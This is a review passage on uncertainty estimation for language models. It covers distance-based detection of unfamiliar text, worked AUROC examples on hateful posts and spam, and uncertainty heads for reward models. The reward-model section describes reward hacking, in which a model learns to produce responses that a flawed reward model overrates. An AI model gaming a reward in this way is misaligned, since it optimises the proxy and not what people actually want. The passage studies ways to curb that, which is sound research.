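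*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) adds a Gaussian process to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small language model, after training. The method stores about 12 million internal activations from Wikipedia text and finds the nearest ones when it processes new text. The resulting uncertainty is used to detect unfamiliar text. Because the method is applied after training, it cannot restore differences between texts that the model has discarded.

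Keeping those differences may not be enough. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) studied features that summarise how a language model's internal representation of a text changes from layer to layer. Its detector measures how far each text lies from the centre of a set of normal texts, adjusting for their spread. The study treated hateful or toxic text as unfamiliar, although the language model may well have seen such text in training.

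A classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 on hateful posts. The distance score used the same features but reached only 0.444, so it tended to rank hateful posts as more normal than ordinary ones. Saghir found that the hateful posts had a more distant centre but were less spread out. Suppose normal texts are spread evenly between −3 and 3 on one feature, and all hateful texts lie at 1. Treating higher values as more suspicious gives an AUROC of 0.67, because hateful texts score higher than two-thirds of normal ones. Using distance from the centre of the normal texts gives 0.33, because two-thirds of normal texts are farther from that centre than the hateful texts are.

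Preserving every distance exactly would not change this ranking. SNGP would probably not help in this example either, because normal training texts surround the hateful ones. In a separate test on ironic tweets, even the distance to the ten nearest normal examples ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

The reversal does not always occur. Distance from the centre worked on spam, with an AUROC of 0.742. In ten other evaluations, Saghir found five scores clearly above chance and five that were inconclusive. Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. One existing score, adapted to input text, had an AUROC of 0.919 for spam, but only 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length.

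### Reward models

A reward model predicts how much people would prefer a response, and developers use it to train language models. If it overrates unusual responses, the language model can learn to produce them, a problem known as reward hacking. With a reliable uncertainty estimate, developers could lower the reward for responses that the reward model may have scored wrongly.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to obtain such estimates. Three measure disagreement between several output networks, several fine-tuned versions of the model, or several passes of Monte Carlo dropout. The fourth, the Bayesian linear head, is similar to SNGP's output layer but has no random features. For a response with feature vector z, its uncertainty is

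√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum covers the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ is a constant. Suppose λ = 1 and there are a hundred comparisons, in each of which the two responses differ only in the first of two features, by 1 unit. The uncertainty is 0.10 for the vector (1, 0) and 1 for (0, 1), a direction the training data give no information about. The uncertainty is also about 1 for (10, 0), so it depends on the vector's length and direction, not on its distance from the training responses.

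The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings, but not all. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model's features fixed did much better when that model had already been tuned as a reward model. *RewardUQ* does not test whether the estimates reduce reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares its own method with six other uncertainty methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, but not with SNGP, DUE or DDU.

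One experiment raises doubts about using distance to estimate uncertainty. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares language models trained with different values of a setting that keeps a model close to its starting point. At higher values, the responses were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data in feature space, but an ensemble of reward models was more uncertain about them. The setting's rank correlation was −1 with distance and +1 with the ensemble's uncertainty. However, the paper measured distance as the angle between a response's features and the average features of a sample of training examples. An average can fall in a gap between clusters of data, so distance to individual training examples might agree better with the ensemble.
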